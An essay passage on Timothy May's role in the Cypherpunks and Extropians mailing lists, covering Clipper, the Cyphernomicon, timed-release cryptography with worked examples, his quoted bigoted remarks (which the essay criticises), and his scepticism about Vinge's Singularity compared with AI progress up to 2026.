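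By September 1994 the administration was backing off Clipper, and May noted that much of what he had written about it was now only of historical interest. He claimed that the Cypherpunks had had "some effect on policy," which seems fair, though by his own count hundreds of articles and editorials had also condemned the chip.

Hal Finney, one of the group's programmers, also saw a drawback to the campaign. Six weeks after the announcement, he complained that work on anonymous mail and digital cash had stalled, and that the motto was turning into "Cypherpunks write letters". In *Clipperpunks Write Code?*, May (1993) agreed that the group's real strength was technical, though he thought Clipper had brought in many of the group's newer readers.

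### Privacy or anarchy

Everyone on the list opposed Clipper, but they disagreed about what encryption was for. They argued about this under the heading "privacy, not anarchy" just before the first-anniversary meeting in September 1993. In *Cypherpunks--Where Do We Go From Here?*, May (1993) told the 35 people there that the group had three competing goals: personal privacy, weaker institutions, and crypto anarchy. He proposed that they spread the tools first and "worry about the politics later". He said encryption would eventually reach a point beyond which only extreme repression could stop it.

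Sameer Parekh (1993), in *Anarchy v. Privacy*, found this sensible but incomplete. He wrote that May had allowed for quarrels between different kinds of anarchist but had left out the members who did not want an anarchic future at all. The group had no party line, and Parekh suggested that people who wanted to debate the finer points of anarchy might use a separate list.

May was open about his main goal, which was to reduce governments' power to coerce and tax. He wrote in the guide that privacy attracted many people, but that this goal was "what really powers the list". He described many members, himself included, as "explicitly anti-democratic". When Doug Cuttrell, who called himself extremely liberal, asked in 1994 about the Ku Klux Klan and contract killing, May replied in *Re: Black Cryptoanarchy* that Cuttrell had correctly seen how badly strong encryption damaged the liberal view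 of society. He added at the end of the post that such "voluntary associations" could not be stopped.

May also disagreed with ordinary privacy campaigners about the law. He opposed data-protection laws, which limit the files that companies can keep on people, and laws against employers snooping on their staff. He thought people should protect their own secrets with technology and leave others free to collect what they could.

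The truce held because both camps wanted the same software. It suited May particularly well because he believed encryption would lead to crypto anarchy on its own, so anyone who spread it for the sake of privacy was also helping to bring about crypto anarchy.

Hughes offered a rule that avoided the quarrel: "Cypherpunks write code." He reasoned that somebody has to write the software that defends privacy, and that software cannot be destroyed once it has spread widely. In *Crypto anarchy in a VW?*, Hughes (1993) argued that what matters is who decides, and that people who build privacy into a system have made the decision themselves. He had followed his own rule by writing the first Cypherpunk remailer in a weekend, spending the first day learning the programming language. He put the forwarding instructions in the plain text of the message, so senders could chain remailers together using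 any mail software.

May interpreted the rule loosely, as a preference for concrete solutions over bickering. He estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the list's 700 members, or fewer than 35 people, wrote cryptographic or security software, and he was not obviously one of them. He used PGP for mail and rarely did much more with it.

May's contribution was to explain what the programs might lead to and to keep several hundred people arguing about it. He wrote up the meetings and posted more than anyone else, which brought in recruits and journalists but produced little software. In *The Future*, May (1994) asked why most of the things the Cypherpunks talked about, apart from remailers, had not happened. Zimmermann had released PGP, the other great success of those years, before the group existed.

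### The Cyphernomicon

May's largest piece of writing for the group was its list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), the *Cyphernomicon*, which he released on September 10, 1994, as version 0.666. The title plays on the *Necronomicon*, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. May gave the FAQ's size as 1.3 megabytes, enough to fill several hundred printed pages. In June he had complained, in *Re: Crime and punishment in cyberspace*, that he was spending all his waking hours on it.

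The guide has chapters on the group's history and goals, PGP, remailers, Clipper, the law, surveillance, digital cash, reputations and crypto anarchy. May wrote it in an outlining program, and much of it is still an outline, with fragments nested under numbered questions. Between these are short essays and quotations from the list. He warned readers that it would contradict itself in places. One example of public-key encryption, which he borrowed from another writer, gives 4 × 6 + 1 as 21 instead of 25. May spotted an error and left it in as an "exercise" for the student. Correcting the number to 25 would make the secret key the same as the public one, because 25 factors only as 5 × 5.

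May was the sole author of the Cyphernomicon, and he insisted that no official Cypherpunks FAQ could exist. "This is the FAQ I wanted written," he told readers, adding that anyone who wanted a different one should write it. He promised that his use of "most" and "many" would reflect his best judgment of members' opinions, and warned that some members would dislike being described as anarchists. Since nobody else finished a guide on this scale, newcomers learned about the group largely from its most radical founder.

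May called the choice between surveillance and freedom the "Great Divide" in the guide, and he still saw no middle ground. Clipper was an attempt at a compromise that offered everyone strong encryption but gave the police a way in. May expected any such compromise to lead gradually to control. May (1993) speculated in *Crypto Anarchy, the Government, and the National Information Infrastructure* that the government would require "license plates" on every packet of data, though he called this his biggest speculative leap.

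### The Four Horsemen

*The Cyphernomicon* also contains May's best-known phrase, the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse": terrorists, pedophiles, drug dealers and money launderers. When a subscriber asked what it meant, the British cryptographer Adam Back, posting as aba (1995), explained it in *Four Horsemen* as a recipe for people who want to stop something but have no good reason. They pick a fear that many people share, announce that criminals of that kind are using the thing, and demand that the government ban it or make it tappable. It does not matter whether the criminals use it any more than they use payphones or hotel rooms.

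May used the phrase to mock a way of arguing, but he did not deny that the horsemen existed. In his guide, he answered "Of course" to the question of whether people could use encryption for "sick and disgusting and dangerous purposes".

The phrase almost certainly dates from later than 1988, the year in which reference works often say he coined it. His manifesto of that year mentions drug dealers and tax evaders without calling them horsemen. The word "Infocalypse" comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, as Rose-Hulman's *Snow Crash Glossary* records, and History of Information's *Neal Stephenson Describes a Metaverse* dates the novel to June 1992. The full phrase therefore probably dates from the two years before the guide. Even so, he may not have been the first to use the image of the horsemen. Elon University has a speech of March 26, 1994, in which the novelist Bruce Sterling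 spoke of the "Four Horsemen of Kidporn, Dope Dealers, Mafia, and Terrorists".

### Messages to the future

One of May's ideas for the list entered the technical literature under his name. *Timed-Release Crypto* (May, 1994) reposts his proposal of February 10, 1993, for sending encrypted messages "into the future", so that nobody could open them for, say, 30 years. Having the sender keep the key for that long would be ordinary secrecy, but if the key circulated with the message, somebody would open it in the first year.

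May's solution was to give the key to independent agents who held such things until a set date as a business. The sender could also split the key so that no single agent had it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, had published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The sender draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 at each step, then gives three agents its heights at steps one, two and three: 10, 13 and 16. Any two agents can reconstruct the line and find its starting height, which is the key. One agent alone can't, because any number of lines pass through a single point. With more complicated curves, the sender can require three agents out of five, or any other combination, so the message can still be read if a few of them go out of business.

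May himself objected that the scheme still depends on trusting the agents. He replied that an agent would not know what its key opened, so it would gain nothing by releasing it early. Rating firms could also deposit test messages and watch for leaks. His answer is reasonable for an ordinary diary, but less so for a secret whose owner has rich enemies who might find the agents and bribe them.

Others on the list doubted that anyone could do better. In September 1995, Bill Stewart argued in *Re: Time release crypto* that "algorithms aren't timebound", meaning that somebody can create now whatever information will open a message in the future. That November, Shields (1995) called May's system too complex and offered a simpler one in *Timed-release crypto and information economics*. May replied in *Re: Timed-release crypto and information economics* that he had meant his own system to be more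 conceptual than practical.

The answer came a few months later. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, credited May with first discussing the problem, and solved it by making the reader work for the key. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and chooses a number t. To open the message, the reader must find 2^(2^t) mod n, which means starting with 2 and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With n = 1,081 and t = 10, the reader gets

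2 → 4 → 16 → 256 → 676 → 794 → 213 → 1,048 → 8 → 64 → 853.

The sender can skip most of this, because only the sender knows that 1,081 = 23 × 47. Euler's theorem implies that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 22 × 46 = 1,012 steps. Ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which leaves the same remainder as 2¹², or 4,096, and that remainder is 853. If the key to the message is 147, the sender publishes 147 + 853 = 1,000. The reader does the ten squarings to find 853, then subtracts it from 1,000 to get the key.

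In practice n has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time. Extra computers help little, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. To delay a machine that does a million squarings a second by one year, the sender sets t at about 31.5 trillion. The sender's shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications. This also answers Stewart's objection. The information that opens the message exists from the start, but the reader cannot reach it without doing the work.

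May had considered this general approach and dismissed it. In the *Cyphernomicon* he called functions that are hard to invert a clumsy basis for timed release, because nobody could predict how hard they would remain. He was right about that weakness, though wrong to dismiss the method. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle designed to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. The reader also has to keep a machine running for the whole delay. *Time-Lock Puzzles in Relation to Bitcoin* (Yu, 2018) describes a later scheme that avoids this by using the Bitcoin network as a clock. May's agents could at least release a message on a particular day, if they were honest.

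### The list's decline and May's reputation

May dated the list's peak to 1993 and 1994, when Clipper was in the news and many members were encountering the ideas for the first time. By 1995 rival lists were forming, some of them moderated and some that excluded politics. Members got bored, took jobs at companies, or founded their own. May found it depressing that so many subscribers cared about the next version of PGP or internet standards without being aware of the long-term implications.

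He refused to let "some nanny" decide what he could post, and stayed. By 2001 volunteers were running the list from several linked machines. Gilmore shut down the original machine that November, and news sites reported the list's death. May called the reports greatly exaggerated, but he did not expect the list to regain its old importance. In *Announcement*, May (2002) invited members to a tenth-anniversary meeting and barbecue at his house in Corralitos.

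May's own reputation fell further than the list's. Popper quotes him as saying in 2003 that he would welcome a nuclear attack on Washington because it would kill "a million criminal politicians" and twice as many "inner-city welfare mutants". After the Cypherpunks faded, May also began expressing racist sentiments in other online groups, and he alienated many old allies.

Gilmore put this down to style, telling Popper that May was deliberately confrontational to get people's attention and then wanted an honest conversation: "He actually cared about the truth". That may describe the man Gilmore knew, but it explains the tone of the remarks better than their targets. The contempt was also older than the obituary suggests. In the *Crypto Anarchy* chapter of his 1994 guide, May had already looked forward to "the end of subsidies of inner city breeders".

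Steven Levy, interviewed for the same obituary, credited May with foresight and called him "ahead of the game". HackerNoon's *Reckoning with the talented and terrible Timothy May, the original crypto anarchist*, a company's blog essay from the month after his death, was harsher, calling his comments bigoted and hard for even the staunchest defenders of free speech to accept. It also pointed out that people now took his work on cryptography less seriously because of those comments, much as his own theory of reputation would predict. May had recommended pseudonyms for years but wrote nearly everything under his own name.

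## On the Extropians list: May's doubts about the Singularity

May made the boldest predictions among the Cypherpunks, but he was often the skeptic on the Extropians list, where he posted heavily until early 1994. The Extropians expected technology to end aging, raise human intelligence and open up space, and many hoped to live to see it. They took their name from "extropy", which the philosopher Max More used as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

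The movement was small but attracted people who later became influential. *A double feature on the extropians* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also lists Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo as the three most likely candidates for Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, adds the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, the main theorist of nanotechnology. Goertzel was uneasy about the movement's harsher side. The roboticist Hans Moravec replied "But I would" when the critic Mark Dery said he would not liken people at the bottom of society to failed reptiles.

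May shared the Extropians' libertarian politics, their interest in digital money and their taste in science fiction. He sympathized with "privately produced law", the idea that communities should make their own rules without a state. In an essay for the list, May (1993) argued that encryption would let any number of "nations" exist at once, each bound only by rules its members had accepted. Members could leave, and outsiders would not know who belonged. He gave the Extropians list as an example.

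He was less patient with Oceania, a plan for a libertarian colony at sea. May pointed out in November 1993 that neither companies nor governments had built such colonies, so the planners had to explain what was out there that ordinary ships couldn't get. He thought an ordinary neighbor might one day use encryption to evade taxes, but would never volunteer to "man the oars on a floating barge". He later raised the same question about the Singularity, asking who would pay to get there.

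### A private list

Most of what May wrote for the Extropians has never been public. Harvey Newstrom recalled in 1999 that the early list was for paying members, that its rules forbade copying posts to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky, replying in *Re: Nextropians* (1999), compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, saying in his own *Re: Nextropians* that he had practically all of the list since it began in 1991 or 1992. Freeman, in *History/archive of list*, had gathered that someone once tried to sell the posts on AMIX, Phil Salin's online information market.

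The public archives start in 1996, so the searchable edition of 256,000 messages described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* does not cover May's years there. His arguments survive mainly in posts he forwarded to the Cypherpunks, such as his confession about BlackNet, and in what he later recalled for them.

For most of 1993 the Extropians list was busier than the Cypherpunks list. Its managers tried to reduce the noise with ratings for posters and quotas on posts. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, called these measures worse than the problem, but declined to explain why he had left. Traffic then collapsed. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded figures showing about three messages a day and teased May that the list had "quieted down since your departure". Vinge joined a two-week debate there in September 1998, more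 than four years after May had left. The debate is part of Hanson (1998), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, used "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create such intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if such intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

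Vinge based the dates on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. Vinge expected many false starts in the software, so he thought thinking machines would probably arrive only after the hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design an improved successor, which could design another in less time. Vinge took this idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s and thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would be built before 2000.

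AI was only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might also "wake up", people might become superhuman by working closely with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He also described how he could be wrong. If single neurons did far more computing than most scientists believed, the hardware of the day might be ten billion times too weak. Chips would then become too complex for people to design, and progress would level off in the early 2000s.

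### May's reply

In July 1994 May told the Cypherpunks that he and Vinge had discussed the Singularity at length, "thus delaying the arrival by some number of seconds". A subscriber, Benjamin McLemore, had asked whether Vinge had a newer estimate of when it would arrive. May answered in *Re: "True Names," chat with Vinge, and Cypherpunks* (1994) that Vinge was not at all strident about his dates. May was more forceful about his own "deep doubts" that dates like these were reasonable.

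He argued briefly that a great deal of progress was still needed, that the current rate was slow, and that nobody had solved the conceptual problems. He called economic incentives "all-important" and mentioned the difficulty of "crossing the desert". He had worked at Intel on AI and on Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research.

He also complained about the effect on engineers. McLemore wanted to start a "Singularity Watch" page to collect promising news. May thought this would do harm, because many bright people he knew already had too many exciting subjects to choose from. He asked why anyone would design "boring things like 10-million transistor chips" if the Singularity was coming on February 13, 2016. He added that most reported breakthroughs were marketing hype.

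May agreed with Vinge that the main route to the Singularity would be an artificially intelligent computer able to design an even better one. He compared this to *The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defense computer takes control of the world. As a former physicist, he also agreed that it needed no exotic physics. But he rejected the timetable and left open whether the Singularity could happen at all, replying "Maybe. But only maybe" when McLemore suggested 2050 as a more realistic date.

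### Crossing the desert

May did not explain the desert in this post, saying only that he had written about it before. He probably meant a long period of development with nothing to sell. A company that can sell each improvement can pay for the next one, but a company whose first useful product is twenty years away needs all its funding in advance and may run out before then. This is an inference, but it fits what he wrote about business before and after.

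The closest match is May's *Funding Cypherpunks Projects* (1997). He had followed four software companies that started with a "grand vision" and then hired programmers to carry it out, and all four had failed. One had spent about $5 million and another reportedly more than $30 million. He thought the best prospects were small, mostly self-funded teams that could change direction as they learned. His list of expensive failures included Symbolics, which made computers for Lisp, and Thinking Machines, which had hosted the 1992 workshop that Vinge cited. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in August 1994, a month after May's reply to McLemore.

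He had also lost money this way. In 1993 he sold $100,000 of stock, including Intel shares, to have about $65,000 after taxes to put into a startup. By 1997, he reckoned, that stock would have been worth about $600,000, and the startup had no product. In *Crypto Winter*, May (2002) wrote that "First we change the world" was "not a good business model".

Vinge had already answered this in his paper, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that competitors cannot pass it up. If that is true of every advance, there is no desert. The two men therefore disagreed about whether half-finished AI would be worth buying.

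May, who had spent years in the chip industry, also doubted that the hardware trend would last. In *Re: (Fwd) 1995 Nanotechnology Conference*, he noted that Gordon Moore had expected progress to slow around 1980. It had not, but May still expected it to. The price of a chip factory had risen from about $50 million to $1.5 billion in a couple of decades, and he warned that at this rate a factory would cost as much as the gross national product by about 2020.

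His arithmetic was wrong. A thirtyfold rise in 20 years becomes, over the 25 years from 1995 to 2020,

30^(25/20) ≈ 70-fold,

which gives a factory costing about $105 billion, or less than 2 percent of America's national product in 1995. Prices would have needed until about 2045 to reach even that year's total. In fact a leading factory cost roughly $20 billion in 2020, so costs rose more slowly than the trend.

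### A Singularity of his own

May had used the word less cautiously about his own subject. In November 1992 he announced that "we appear to be entering the long-awaited 'Crypto Singularity'", meaning extremely rapid changes in outlook, technology and culture. He credited the term to Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. His evidence was the new encrypted remailers, the spread of PGP, a police crackdown on hackers, interest from journalists, and more than 500 comments on a proposal to register encryption keys. He expected things to become "very interesting and very sticky" within months.

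A year later May had dropped the word. He told the Extropians that he preferred "crypto phase change", because nothing ever truly spikes to infinity. He compared cryptography to a seed crystal, which can make a whole solution solidify at once. The new term better described a sudden but finite change. May was objecting to Vinge's metaphor more than to his argument, which required only that progress become too fast for people to follow.

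Clipper arrived five months after the first announcement, so May was right that trouble was near. The larger change took much longer. By 2002 he was calling the period a "Crypto Winter", which he blamed partly on the war on terrorism. PGP had become so awkward that he had mostly stopped using it.

### Nanotechnology and quantum computers

May's surviving posts on nanotechnology are consistent. Drexler had proposed machines that would build other machines atom by atom, including a computer made of sliding molecular rods. May had read the proposal while working at Intel and was convinced that the physics was sound, though the design was impractical. He wrote in *Re: Definitions, Nanotech* (1992) that nobody was close to building even a single gear. Some enthusiasts expected machines that could copy themselves in 15 to 20 years. May answered "Perhaps", but he thought such machines would come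 eventually, barring catastrophes.

He knew Drexler, and for a couple of years he attended a monthly nanotechnology group in Palo Alto. In 1995 he said the technology was essentially as far off as when he and Drexler had met ten years earlier. In 1997 he put Drexler's version "several decades away" and biological forms nearer, as quoted in *Re: Recreational pharmaceuticals by genetic engineering*. His caution was justified, since the enthusiasts' 20-year forecast expired in 2012 without a self-copying machine.

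He did worse on quantum computing, which was closer to his training. McLemore had named it as a possible breakthrough, and May answered that both it and quantum teleportation were "probably not real". Physicists in Innsbruck carried out quantum teleportation in 1997, transferring the state of one photon to another. In 2001 researchers from IBM and Stanford used a small quantum computer to factor the number 15.

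The subject mattered for crypto anarchy because Peter Shor of Bell Laboratories had shown in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption on which May relied. By August 1995 May had retreated to saying that quantum codebreaking was "very, very, very far off". This claim held up much better. Thirty years later, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a standard key would take just under a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The largest machines at the time had roughly a thousand.

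### The doubts in 2026

May's doubt about incentives has held up worst, at least for AI. Half-finished AI turned out to be worth a great deal, and OpenAI and Anthropic now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The chips used to train the breakthrough image-recognition program of 2012 existed because people bought them to play video games. Revenue did not cover everything. OpenAI began as a nonprofit living on donations, and DeepMind depended for years on Google's money. But investors kept paying because each generation of models attracted more customers. Both companies also started with the kind of grand vision that May thought fatal.

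It was fair to call AI progress slow in 1994 and for well over a decade afterwards, but it no longer is. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up a key computation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AI is therefore doing part of the work of designing its successors, the route that May and Vinge agreed on, though people still do much of it.

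The conceptual problems are harder to judge, because engineers got around many of them by training ever larger networks on ever more data, without first working out what intelligence is. Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. May was right that the understanding was missing, but engineers made progress without it.

His worry about distraction looks mistaken on balance. Engineers kept designing chips, and by 2024 Nvidia was selling one with 208 billion transistors, about 20,000 times as many as in May's example. The people who talked about the Singularity helped start the companies that used those chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building human-level AI and had helped DeepMind get funding when few others took the idea seriously.

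It is not yet clear whether Vinge or May was right about the date. Vinge's "within thirty years" has passed, but his outer limit of 2030 has not. People still direct the building of each new model, so the runaway he described has not begun. In October 2025 OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, which is within Vinge's window. Even a delay of several years would not quite vindicate May, because he doubted "anything like" Vinge's timetable. A Singularity in 2035 would come five years after Vinge's limit but fifteen years before 2050, the date to which May said "maybe".
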